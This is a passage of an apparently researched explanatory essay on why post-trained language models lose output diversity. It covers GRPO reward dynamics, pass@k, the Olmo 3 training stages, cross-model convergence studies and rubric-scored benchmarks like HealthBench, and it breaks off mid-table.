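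Training with an answer key led to a higher average pass@k than training with a majority vote. When the researchers trained on the 7,500 problems, Qwen3-1.7B's average rose from 49.6 to 55.4 percent with the key and to 52.5 percent with the vote. The Llama model's average fell from 46.3 to 45.5 percent with the key and to 42.2 percent with the vote.

### How a fixed answer key narrows output

A model trained with an answer key can still lose variety. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that the reward depends only on the total probability of correct answers. A policy that always uses one correct method gets the same reward as one that uses ten equally often. Chance in sampling therefore determines whether the model keeps using the other nine.

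Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.6 and by a geometric argument with probability 0.3, and makes a mistake the rest of the time. In a typical group of ten, six answers use algebra, three use geometry and one is wrong. All nine correct answers have the same advantage, +0.33. But the update reinforces algebra six times and geometry three times, so algebra gets twice the total push. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between two correct methods is proportional to

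advantage × group size × (probability of the commoner method − probability of the rarer one)

The ratio grows, and the gap that causes this usually grows too. In a toy model with one adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, training that cuts the error rate from 10 to 1 percent raises algebra's share from 60 to 79 percent and lowers geometry's from 30 to 20 percent, even though geometry received full reward every time.

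A method that becomes rare enough may disappear. A method with a probability of 1 percent appears in only about 8 percent of groups of eight samples, and the other groups reinforce only its competitors. Methods that start out equally likely can also disappear. In a controlled experiment with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that chance differences in the early samples determined which one became dominant.

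Here a fixed standard does move a model toward what was already typical of it. The reward does not favour algebra, but the model starts out using algebra more often. Unlike the fixed standard, the consensus reward can also strengthen a common wrong answer.

In an experiment in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both outcomes early in training but later produced almost only the one with 35 paths. The paper calls such collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, because average reward weights each outcome by its current probability. That claim is too strong for an actual training run, because GRPO reinforces correct answers only when other answers in the group are wrong. Once every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are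 zero, so a policy can finish training still using both methods.

### Paying more for the rarer correct answer

The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's share of the group. If the program can tell the two methods apart, each algebraic answer gets a reward of 1/0.6, or 1.67, each geometric answer gets 3.33, and the wrong answer still gets 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −0.33 for algebra, +1.33 for geometry and −2 for the wrong answer. The update therefore discourages the more common correct method until the two are balanced. This combines a criterion score with an infrequency score, so rarity raises the reward only when the answer is correct.

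The researchers tested this on HypoSpace, a set of tasks with many valid answers, such as listing the block structures that fit a given view from above. The share of valid answers the model found rose from 32 to 90 percent on the block structures, from 16 to 44 percent on a causal inference task, and from 10 to 61 percent on a task with logical programs. However, the program has to estimate each outcome's probability from a small group, and the results were sensitive to the group's size. With groups of four, the model found 18 percent of the valid answers on the causal task.

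Lochab and colleagues redistribute the reinforcement more gently. They keep the total advantage of the correct answers fixed but give a larger share of it to those to which the model assigns lower probability. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO pass@1 | Equalised pass@1 | GRPO pass@64 | Equalised pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
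| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

The smallest model lost two points of average accuracy in exchange for the wider coverage, and the other two lost almost none. Pass@64 is only indirect evidence of variety, since a model that can solve a problem in two ways can lose one and still solve it. The loss shows up on problems where the favoured method fails. Lochab and colleagues therefore also measured the share of equations in each correct solution that appeared in none of the others. The average share rose from 18 to 22 percent.

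A narrowed model may still be able to use the methods it has stopped choosing. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that, in the number puzzle Countdown, training changed the probabilities of the opening move 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps. When the researchers started the model on a neglected route, it could usually still finish. Interventions aimed at the opening move restored up to 38 percent of the solution coverage without lowering pass@1.

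### What a fall in pass@k proves

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues took the decline of pass@k at large k as evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't give a model reasoning abilities beyond those of its base model. If the base model solves more problems in 256 attempts than the trained one, training seems only to have reduced the number of attempts the model needs for problems it could already solve.

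Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a net decline can hide gains. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1/8, pass@256 is already practically 100 percent. Further training on a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts can therefore raise pass@1 a lot but can hardly raise pass@256. It can also narrow the policy and make other problems harder to solve. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. On two difficult benchmarks, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training data raised average pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

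*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the damage occurs on problems the base model can solve but usually gets wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 5 percent, it is missing from two thirds of groups of eight answers, and no answer in those groups earns a reward under the key.

Chen and colleagues looked for hidden gains by tracking the problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Luck could account for part of the gain, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time. In a more convincing second test, they updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

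A model trained with ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from those problems, because all eight rewards are equal. Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely and leaves more probability for other answers. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to unsolved problems and none to those the model solves often.

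| Training | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Boundary gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The ten-point gain over the base model on the AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. The results across benchmarks are more consistent, with the method's pass@256 at least equalling the base model's on all four in the study. These results undermine the claim that a falling pass@256 shows a model has gained no new ability, at least for the 7-billion-parameter models in the study, but they don't show that the new abilities are extensive.

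The method scores one to three points lower than GRPO on pass@1, so a developer whose users see only one answer may reasonably prefer GRPO. A narrow policy is a bigger problem for someone who can generate hundreds of answers and check them automatically. Stopping training early also helps. With a related training method on MinervaMath, a set of technical problems, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 77.9 to 79.4 percent, compared with 80.9 percent for the base model. It also lowered pass@1 by about three points.

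## Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

A 2026 study of the Olmo 3 models found that they lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. This is one of several stages that turn a base model into an assistant. It is often followed by a preference stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning usually comes last. Nothing scores the model's own answers during supervised fine-tuning, so if evaluators cause the loss of variety, most of it should come later. For some years before the study, the evidence seemed to fit that prediction.

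### The case against the preference stage

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a model's summaries before and after RLHF, a comparison later papers often cite. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained the fine-tuned model with RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

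The RLHF model's summaries were better, but its 16 summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. The two models did not differ meaningfully on a measure of logical contradiction. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike.

Even in this study, the reward model doesn't seem to be the only cause of the lost variety. Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries by the fine-tuned model. Across different posts, these summaries were at least roughly as varied as the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones. A heavier KL penalty, which should have kept the RLHF model closer to its varied starting point, reduced variety further.

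The main comparison also left out the base model, so it couldn't show whether supervised fine-tuning had already reduced variety. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) nonetheless cites the study as showing that the loss came from the RLHF stage and that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, had reported that both stages affect diversity, in different ways.

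Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF in models trained to follow general instructions. They suspected that their measures worked badly on long answers. But those models had learned from the answers of a single OpenAI model, so supervised fine-tuning may have left little variety for RLHF to remove.

### Three routes from one base model

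The Allen Institute for AI has released Olmo 3 with its training data and with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each training stage. This allowed *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) to include the base model. The study covered 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model and 12 others from three training routes.

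- The Think models reason at length before they answer. They first learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct models answer directly. They learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

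After supervised fine-tuning, the Think and Instruct models went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other, without a separate reward model. Both then went through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, using a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. They removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers, using four measures:

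- Lexical diversity counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the answers, with a correction for length.
- Semantic diversity is the average distance between the answers after another model has turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same and close to 1 when they are unrelated.
- Logical diversity depends on how often statements in one answer imply or contradict those in another. It exceeds 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.
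- The Vendi score turns the semantic similarities into an effective number of different answers, here from 1 to 16.

Suppose 16 answers form two unrelated groups of eight, with identical answers inside each group. Semantic diversity is 0.53, because 64 of the 120 pairs contain answers from different groups. The Vendi score is 2. If the groups have 12 and 4 members instead, the figures fall to 0.40 and 1.75. Both measures use the same similarities, so neither independently confirms the other.

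### The loss at each stage

The table shows how semantic diversity changed, as a percentage of the base model's and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93 |

In the Instruct row, the developers began supervised fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. Variety therefore fell from 100 percent to 38 with the two teachers, rose to 62 with the broader examples, then fell to 39 with DPO and finally to 34. The second round of supervised fine-tuning increased variety on 13 of the 15 tasks.

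Before DPO, the Think model had only 38 percent of the base model's variety left, and DPO removed about a tenth of that. In the Instruct model, DPO removed more than a third of the remaining variety, so its small effect on the Think model doesn't show that preference training is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how much variety each model still had. The preference data also differed, since the Instruct data included additional pairs judged by a GPT model.

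The change in variety depends on the measure. On story prompts, the Think model's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Counting only word sequences would therefore suggest that training made the stories more than three times as varied. The base model's lexical score was probably low partly because base models tend to repeat themselves at a low sampling temperature. The base model scored 0.36 at its recommended settings, which include a higher temperature.

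The 93 percent for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had changed little in other respects, and a model that training hardly changes can easily keep its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored between 50 and 61 percent, compared with 56 for the base model and 93 for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that more specific rewards reduce a model's variety more. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's variety, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88 percent. But the first figure depends heavily on one task, predicting a program's output, where that model was twice as varied as the base model. Without that task, the averages are about 93 and 89 percent. A version trained on code for longer kept more variety on most tasks, which also doesn't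 fit the suggestion well.

The researchers then made the Think models answer without reasoning first, in case the reasoning was narrowing the answers. Variety did not recover on most tasks. The researchers conclude that it recovered on none, but their own figures show a clear recovery on the three summary tasks, where the final Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17. The summaries also got much worse, so much of the added variety may have been of little use.

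### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A model's answers can become less varied simply because it makes fewer mistakes, and that loss is harmless. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured semantic diversity twice, once over all 16 answers to each problem and once over only the correct ones. If training only removed errors, the correct answers should be as varied as before.

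The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four of these tasks. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
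| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares but the same order of tasks, with 83 percent on IFEval, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval. A correct answer on IFEval only has to obey constraints such as a minimum length, so many different answers can be correct, and training removed a good part of that variety. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety was in programs that didn't work.

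The HumanEval figure may understate the narrowing. A problem counts toward a model's correct-answer average only if the model answers it correctly in at least two of 16 attempts. The base model solves few HumanEval problems, so its average comes from the easier ones, where correct programs probably look alike anyway. However, the average structural distance between correct programs shows a similar contrast, falling from 0.93 to 0.69 on MBPP but staying at 0.59 on HumanEval.

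After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model solved about two thirds of the HumanEval problems, far more than the base model. Its answers as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's, at 0.439, but its correct answers were less varied, at 0.071.

Variety among correct answers is useful when a majority vote over a model's answers determines the final one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent, but the Think model's only from 93 to 93.4. The Think model had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison is on algebra problems, where an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49 percent. The RL-Zero model had twice the variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

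### Better stories, but fewer kinds

Stories have no answer key, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to compare each tuned model's stories with the base model's. The final Think and Instruct models' stories won more than 97 percent of these comparisons. Semantic diversity fell by 63 percent in both models. Sixteen stories from the base model had a Vendi score of 6.9, equivalent to 6.9 entirely different stories, while 16 from either tuned model scored 2.6.

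The judge compared one story from each model at a time and never saw the other fifteen, so a model could win every comparison by writing the same good story each time. The tuned model is much better for a reader who wants one story, but it may not be better for a teacher who wants a different story for each pupil. It is also unclear how much of the base model's variety was worth having. The base model lost 97 percent of comparisons, so it probably wrote badly in many different ways, and without an answer key the researchers couldn't exclude the bad stories.

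Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, produced most of the gain in win rate and most of the loss of variety. After this stage alone, the Think model won 96.8 percent of comparisons and had lost 56 percent of the base model's variety. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the win rate by another half a point and reduced variety by another seven points. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half their comparisons, so their stories were no better than the base model's.

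### How imitation narrows a model

These results are evidence against the claim that evaluators are the main direct cause of narrowing. In the Think route, variety fell by 62 points when the model was trained to imitate two teachers, and by 4 points during DPO. Raters' preference for familiar text can't directly affect a model that is only copying examples.

Scoring can reduce variety indirectly, because the teachers had been trained against evaluators. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned to reason with GRPO. If its answers had already lost variety, the Think model would have copied that loss along with the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure the teachers' own variety, so nobody knows how much of the 62 points came from the teachers.

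The study also does not show that the number of teachers is what matters, although the researchers advise developers to use more of them. The Think and Instruct data also differ in their prompts, format and the models that wrote the answers. Because the Instruct model started from Think's weights, its results also partly reflect the effects of retraining a model that had already lost variety. An experiment that used two, five and ten teachers with the same prompts, and started from the base model each time, would settle much of this.

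The sampling settings are less of a worry. Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings for every model, including a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1. This lowered the base model's semantic diversity by 11 percent, which makes the later losses look smaller. They did not report how much the settings changed the tuned models' diversity.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied imitation in which no evaluator played a part at any stage. They invented a language of 1,024 tokens in which the 16 previous tokens determine the probabilities of the next one. They trained small models from scratch on samples of it, 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate exactly how concentrated each model's output should have been.

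The measure of variety is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws give the same token. At most sample sizes the models were too concentrated, so their draws matched too often. At the smallest sizes they were too varied. Both errors shrank as the data grew.

A coin shows why imperfect fitting tends to concentrate output. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time. Suppose one model, after seeing a small sample, estimates the chance of heads at 60 percent, and another estimates it at 40. Their average is exactly right, yet each model's own tosses match 52 percent of the time, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In general, the average excess in collisions over many models is

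variance + squared bias + 2 × Σ p(a) b(a)

where p(a) is the true probability of token a, and b(a) is the average error in the models' estimates of it. The first two terms can't be negative, so they always push toward concentration. The last term can be negative, as when a model hasn't yet learned which tokens are common and spreads its guesses too widely.

With enough data, a model becomes about as varied as the source it imitates. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the error in the collision probability is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the error is at most 0.1.

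They also fine-tuned four existing assistants on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people from the same demographic group. The fourth started close to the human rate, but its answers became too concentrated when it was fine-tuned on small samples. After about 3,000 examples, the typical rate of matching answers for all four was within 10 percent of the human rate on every survey. Supervised fine-tuning restored variety here because the examples came from many people who disagreed.

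Training examples that all agree have the opposite effect. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one, and the target answer always took the same side. Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics they hadn't trained on. With more training, they often chose it even when told to answer from the other point of view, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched that view. Fine-tuning them only to recognise which answer matched a given view restored much of this ability.

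Dierking and colleagues got similar results from RLHF and DPO, so a one-sided training signal can make a model's answers less varied with or without an evaluator. Their data was deliberately extreme, though. When every question comes with one answer to copy, a model that fits the data perfectly gives that answer a probability of 100 percent.

The Olmo 3 Think data lies between the surveys and these one-sided examples. It contains 2.3 million worked answers, so chance errors from a small sample probably explain little of the lost variety. It seems more likely that the model learned its two teachers' habits well, which would also explain why broader examples brought some of the variety back.

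## Whether different models converge, and on what

If developers' evaluators share a norm, the models the developers build separately should come to resemble one another. Models that learned from the same teacher models or web pages would also be alike, so resemblance alone wouldn't prove a shared norm. It also matters where the models' answers come from.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that today's models are strikingly alike. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as one for a social media motto, and chose 100 for close study. More than 70 models (25 covered in detail) answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness. They compared the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists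 that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.

When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers paired at random from the whole pool scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a phone case.

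The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw a larger cluster of answers calling time a river and a smaller one calling it a weaver.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

A similarity threshold means little unless we know how often answers with different ideas pass it. Two metaphors about time are similar in subject, length and style, whatever they compare time to. The random pairs of answers don't control for this because they mostly respond to different requests. For example, one answer might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

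Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a more demanding comparison, using answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the answers of 43 of the original models, which Jiang's team had shared with them, by idea. For 50 prompts they ran a clustering algorithm on the embeddings, and for 15 they had a language model label the ideas in the answers.

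| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, separated by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |

The original pairs pass the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains. The effect looked much larger in the comparison with random pairs because almost none of those pass.

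Even the remaining gap doesn't show that models repeat themselves more than people do, because the new comparison leaves out every pair that shares an idea, and people share ideas too. If 30 percent of pairs of human answers shared an idea, and 90 percent of those pairs scored above 0.8 compared with 20 percent of the others, then 41 percent of all human pairs would score above 0.8. The 61 percent also comes from pairs of answers written by the same model, so it is evidence of repetition within models, not agreement between them.

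To measure agreement between models, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted the models that had written them. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the count would be 1 if each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, and about 22 if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

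Convergence in the time metaphors can be measured without a threshold, by counting what each answer compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models. A river appears in 80.5 percent of them and a weaver in 13.6 percent, and some answers make several comparisons. In 2,150 of the original answers, a river appears in 90.2 percent and a weaver in 3.3 percent. The answers therefore consist of one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, and the description of two clusters was wrong. This correction does little to rebut convergence, since about nine in ten of those original answers use a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it is a poor guide to the rest.

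Neither study has a matched human sample. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small human pilot but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so without human answers to the same request, it is unclear how much the models exaggerate a human habit.

### Models compared with people

Other studies do include people, though on different tasks. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 102 people and 22 older models creativity tests, such as naming unusual uses for a fork. The models' answers were more alike than the people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in layout.

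Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had answered similar questions around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' responses and 36 percent of the students'. For instance, 31 percent of students named oak first when asked for trees. The tasks weren't identical, because the students had listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first. A broader sample of people would also probably have varied more than students from one country.

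D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. An automated judge then saw one story and picked which of two others had a narrative more similar to it. The judge agreed with human judges 82 percent of the time.

When the first story and one of the candidates came from the same model, the judge usually matched them, and did so 80 to 90 percent of the time for most of the larger models. When people had written both, the judge matched them only 30.8 percent of the time and otherwise picked the model's story, so it usually judged a human story to be closer to a model's story than to another person's.

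If the models wrote near the centre of human storytelling, their stories would match most people's stories more closely than another person's would. This is because, when points scatter independently around a centre, the average squared distance between two of them is twice the average squared distance from a point to the centre. D K and Hatzel accordingly describe the strongest models as converging on a generic "mean" narrative. In a second test that kept only confident judgements, human stories matched each other 6.8 percent of the time against the four strongest models and 50 percent against three small Olmo 3 models. The small models' stories were just as uniform but apparently lay away from the centre.

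This is the most direct evidence so far of a shift toward the centre of human writing, though the human sample may exaggerate it. Every human story had at least 100 upvotes, and if readers prefer unexpected plots, these stories may be more unusual than most human writing. The models may also have followed the prompt more closely, which would make their stories a little more like everyone else's.

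### Favourites that are rare in books

A story with an average plot can still have very unusual characters. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words. Half had a lighthouse, and a quarter had someone called Elias. The table gives occurrences per million words in these stories and in three other collections.

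| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Web fiction | Stories in Olmo 3's tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The name Elias appears about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in the novels. A model that imitated the corpus would hardly ever use it, so the models' shared favourite isn't the corpus norm.

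*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* supports this with 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. In the English stories, 18 percent of the named characters are called Elara, 12.3 percent Tiber and 7.5 percent Leo. Jacob, the most popular name in the American birth register used for comparison, accounts for only 0.7 percent of births. In English, Spanish and German, the five most common names in the stories don't overlap with the five most common in the registers. In French, Leo leads both lists, with 16.6 percent of characters and 0.7 percent of births. Published fiction is a better comparison than birth registers because novelists don't name characters in proportion to births, but both comparisons lead to the same conclusion.

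The models agree less than they appear to from these totals. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most often chose Elias, Qwen 3.6 Elara and GPT-5.4 Nano Mira. Tiber comes second in the English list, although only the Gemma models favoured it. A pooled list of favourites can therefore look like a consensus when one family of models supplies much of it.

Models told to avoid their favourite answers mostly settle on new ones. When the researchers told each model to avoid its 20 most frequent names, the top name's average share fell from 21 to 8 percent, but Gemma 3 then named 44 characters Hemlock in about 200 stories. Parikh saw something similar across models. Most name Edison as an inventor, and 95 percent of the remaining answers are Tesla. The tendency to settle on one answer seems partly separate from which answer the models settle on.

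### Common words and common answers

Parikh also tested whether models give the word they have seen most often. The favourite answer was the one most common in text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables were "potato", while 92 percent were "carrot". If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, their favourites would have averaged 12 percent of the responses instead of 63 percent.

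However, a word's overall frequency is a poor measure of the corpus norm. People write "potato" in recipes and shopping lists, so its frequency doesn't show how often they give it as an example of a vegetable. A base model's predictions are a closer measure. For each category, Parikh took about six of the assistants' most common answers and checked which one each base model assigned the highest probability. That answer was also the assistants' favourite in 56 to 68 percent of categories, against 17 percent by chance. Many one-word favourites therefore seem to be typical answers that assistants give far too often, whereas Elias was rare to begin with.

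The river metaphor for time may be a favourite of the first kind. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked three base models to complete the sentence "time is". The metaphors varied and included a rubber band and a worm. But when they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the request, the Llama 3.1 base model chose a river 87 percent of the time, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 chose a thief 85 and 76 percent of the time, respectively.

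A base model can have a strong favourite before any evaluator has scored it, though base models don't all have the same one. It is less clear that the favourite comes from human writing, since the cheerful opening may lead a base model to imitate the chatbot prose in its training data.

### How training can add a favourite

Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples. One example that called time a river reinforced the model's most common metaphor, but one that called time a sandwich had no lasting effect. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor, less than 1 percent of the training examples, were enough for the model to learn it. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is therefore too strong.

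A model can acquire a favourite word during ordinary training. Parikh asked successive versions of Olmo 3.1 32B to pick a word, about 200 times each. The base model never produced "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, the word was the most common answer, at 14 percent, although it appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. Its share fell to 7 percent after preference training and 2 percent after reinforcement learning, so the stages that used evaluators made it less common.

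Across all 96 prompts, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of this model's answers that matched the 105 assistants' favourite answer from 23 to 54 percent, and the later stages raised it only to 57 percent. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer the question at all. Still, most of the convergence appeared before any evaluator scored the model, as did most of the loss of variety in the smaller Olmo 3 models.

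The origin of Elias is harder to establish. The 3,053 tuning stories mentioned earlier, which contain at least one of Hamilton and Mimno's 11 words, make up only 3.8 percent of the stories in Olmo 3's tuning data, so frequency there doesn't explain the habit either. The share is 3 percent in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the data for reinforcement learning. The increase might mean raters liked these stories, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair, and the rejected one may have contained one of the words too. Retraining the model without the 3,053 stories would show whether they matter.

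### Scores for equally good answers

Evaluators could still cause convergence if they scored one of several equally good answers higher than the rest, and if different developers' evaluators favored the same one. Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence on the first condition. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human choices for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with the scores of six reward models and four LLM judges, and with how predictable the answers were to 56 language models. All three measures matched the average human rating less well when people rated the answers about equally good and when people disagreed about them.

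Part of that decline is arithmetic, because scores correlate less strongly with ratings when the ratings vary less. If a reward model's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.6, and selecting certain answers halves the standard deviation of the ratings, the correlation falls to about 0.35 even though the reward model is just as accurate. Answers that people disagree about may also have middling average ratings, which would narrow the range in the same way.

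The correlations also don't show which answers the scores favour. A reward model that overrated the thief would match human ratings as badly as one that overrated the river, but only the second would push a model further toward the usual answer. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare the scores of common and rare answers that people rated equally. They would also have to check whether different companies' reward models favour the same kind of answer.

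## HealthBench and other benchmarks scored by rubric

A rubric puts the reasons for a score in writing before any model has answered, whereas when a reward model scores one response above another, there is no written reason to look up. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large example of a benchmark scored by rubric and comes close to what Glaser meant by a criterion-referenced measure.

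According to *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' guide to a public version of the test, OpenAI collected 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. It worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, according to TechRound, or nearly ten per conversation. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something the answer should avoid. About 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness, 33 percent accuracy and 8 percent the quality of communication.

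An LLM judge reads the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. It does this separately for every criterion. The answer's score is

(points earned − penalties) / total points of the positive criteria

Suppose someone writes that they have had chest pain for an hour, and the rubric has these four criteria (an invented example).

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
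|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 10 | yes | no |
| Asks about other symptoms | 7 | no | yes |
| Explains the advice in plain language | 5 | yes | yes |
| Recommends a prescription drug | −6 | yes | no |
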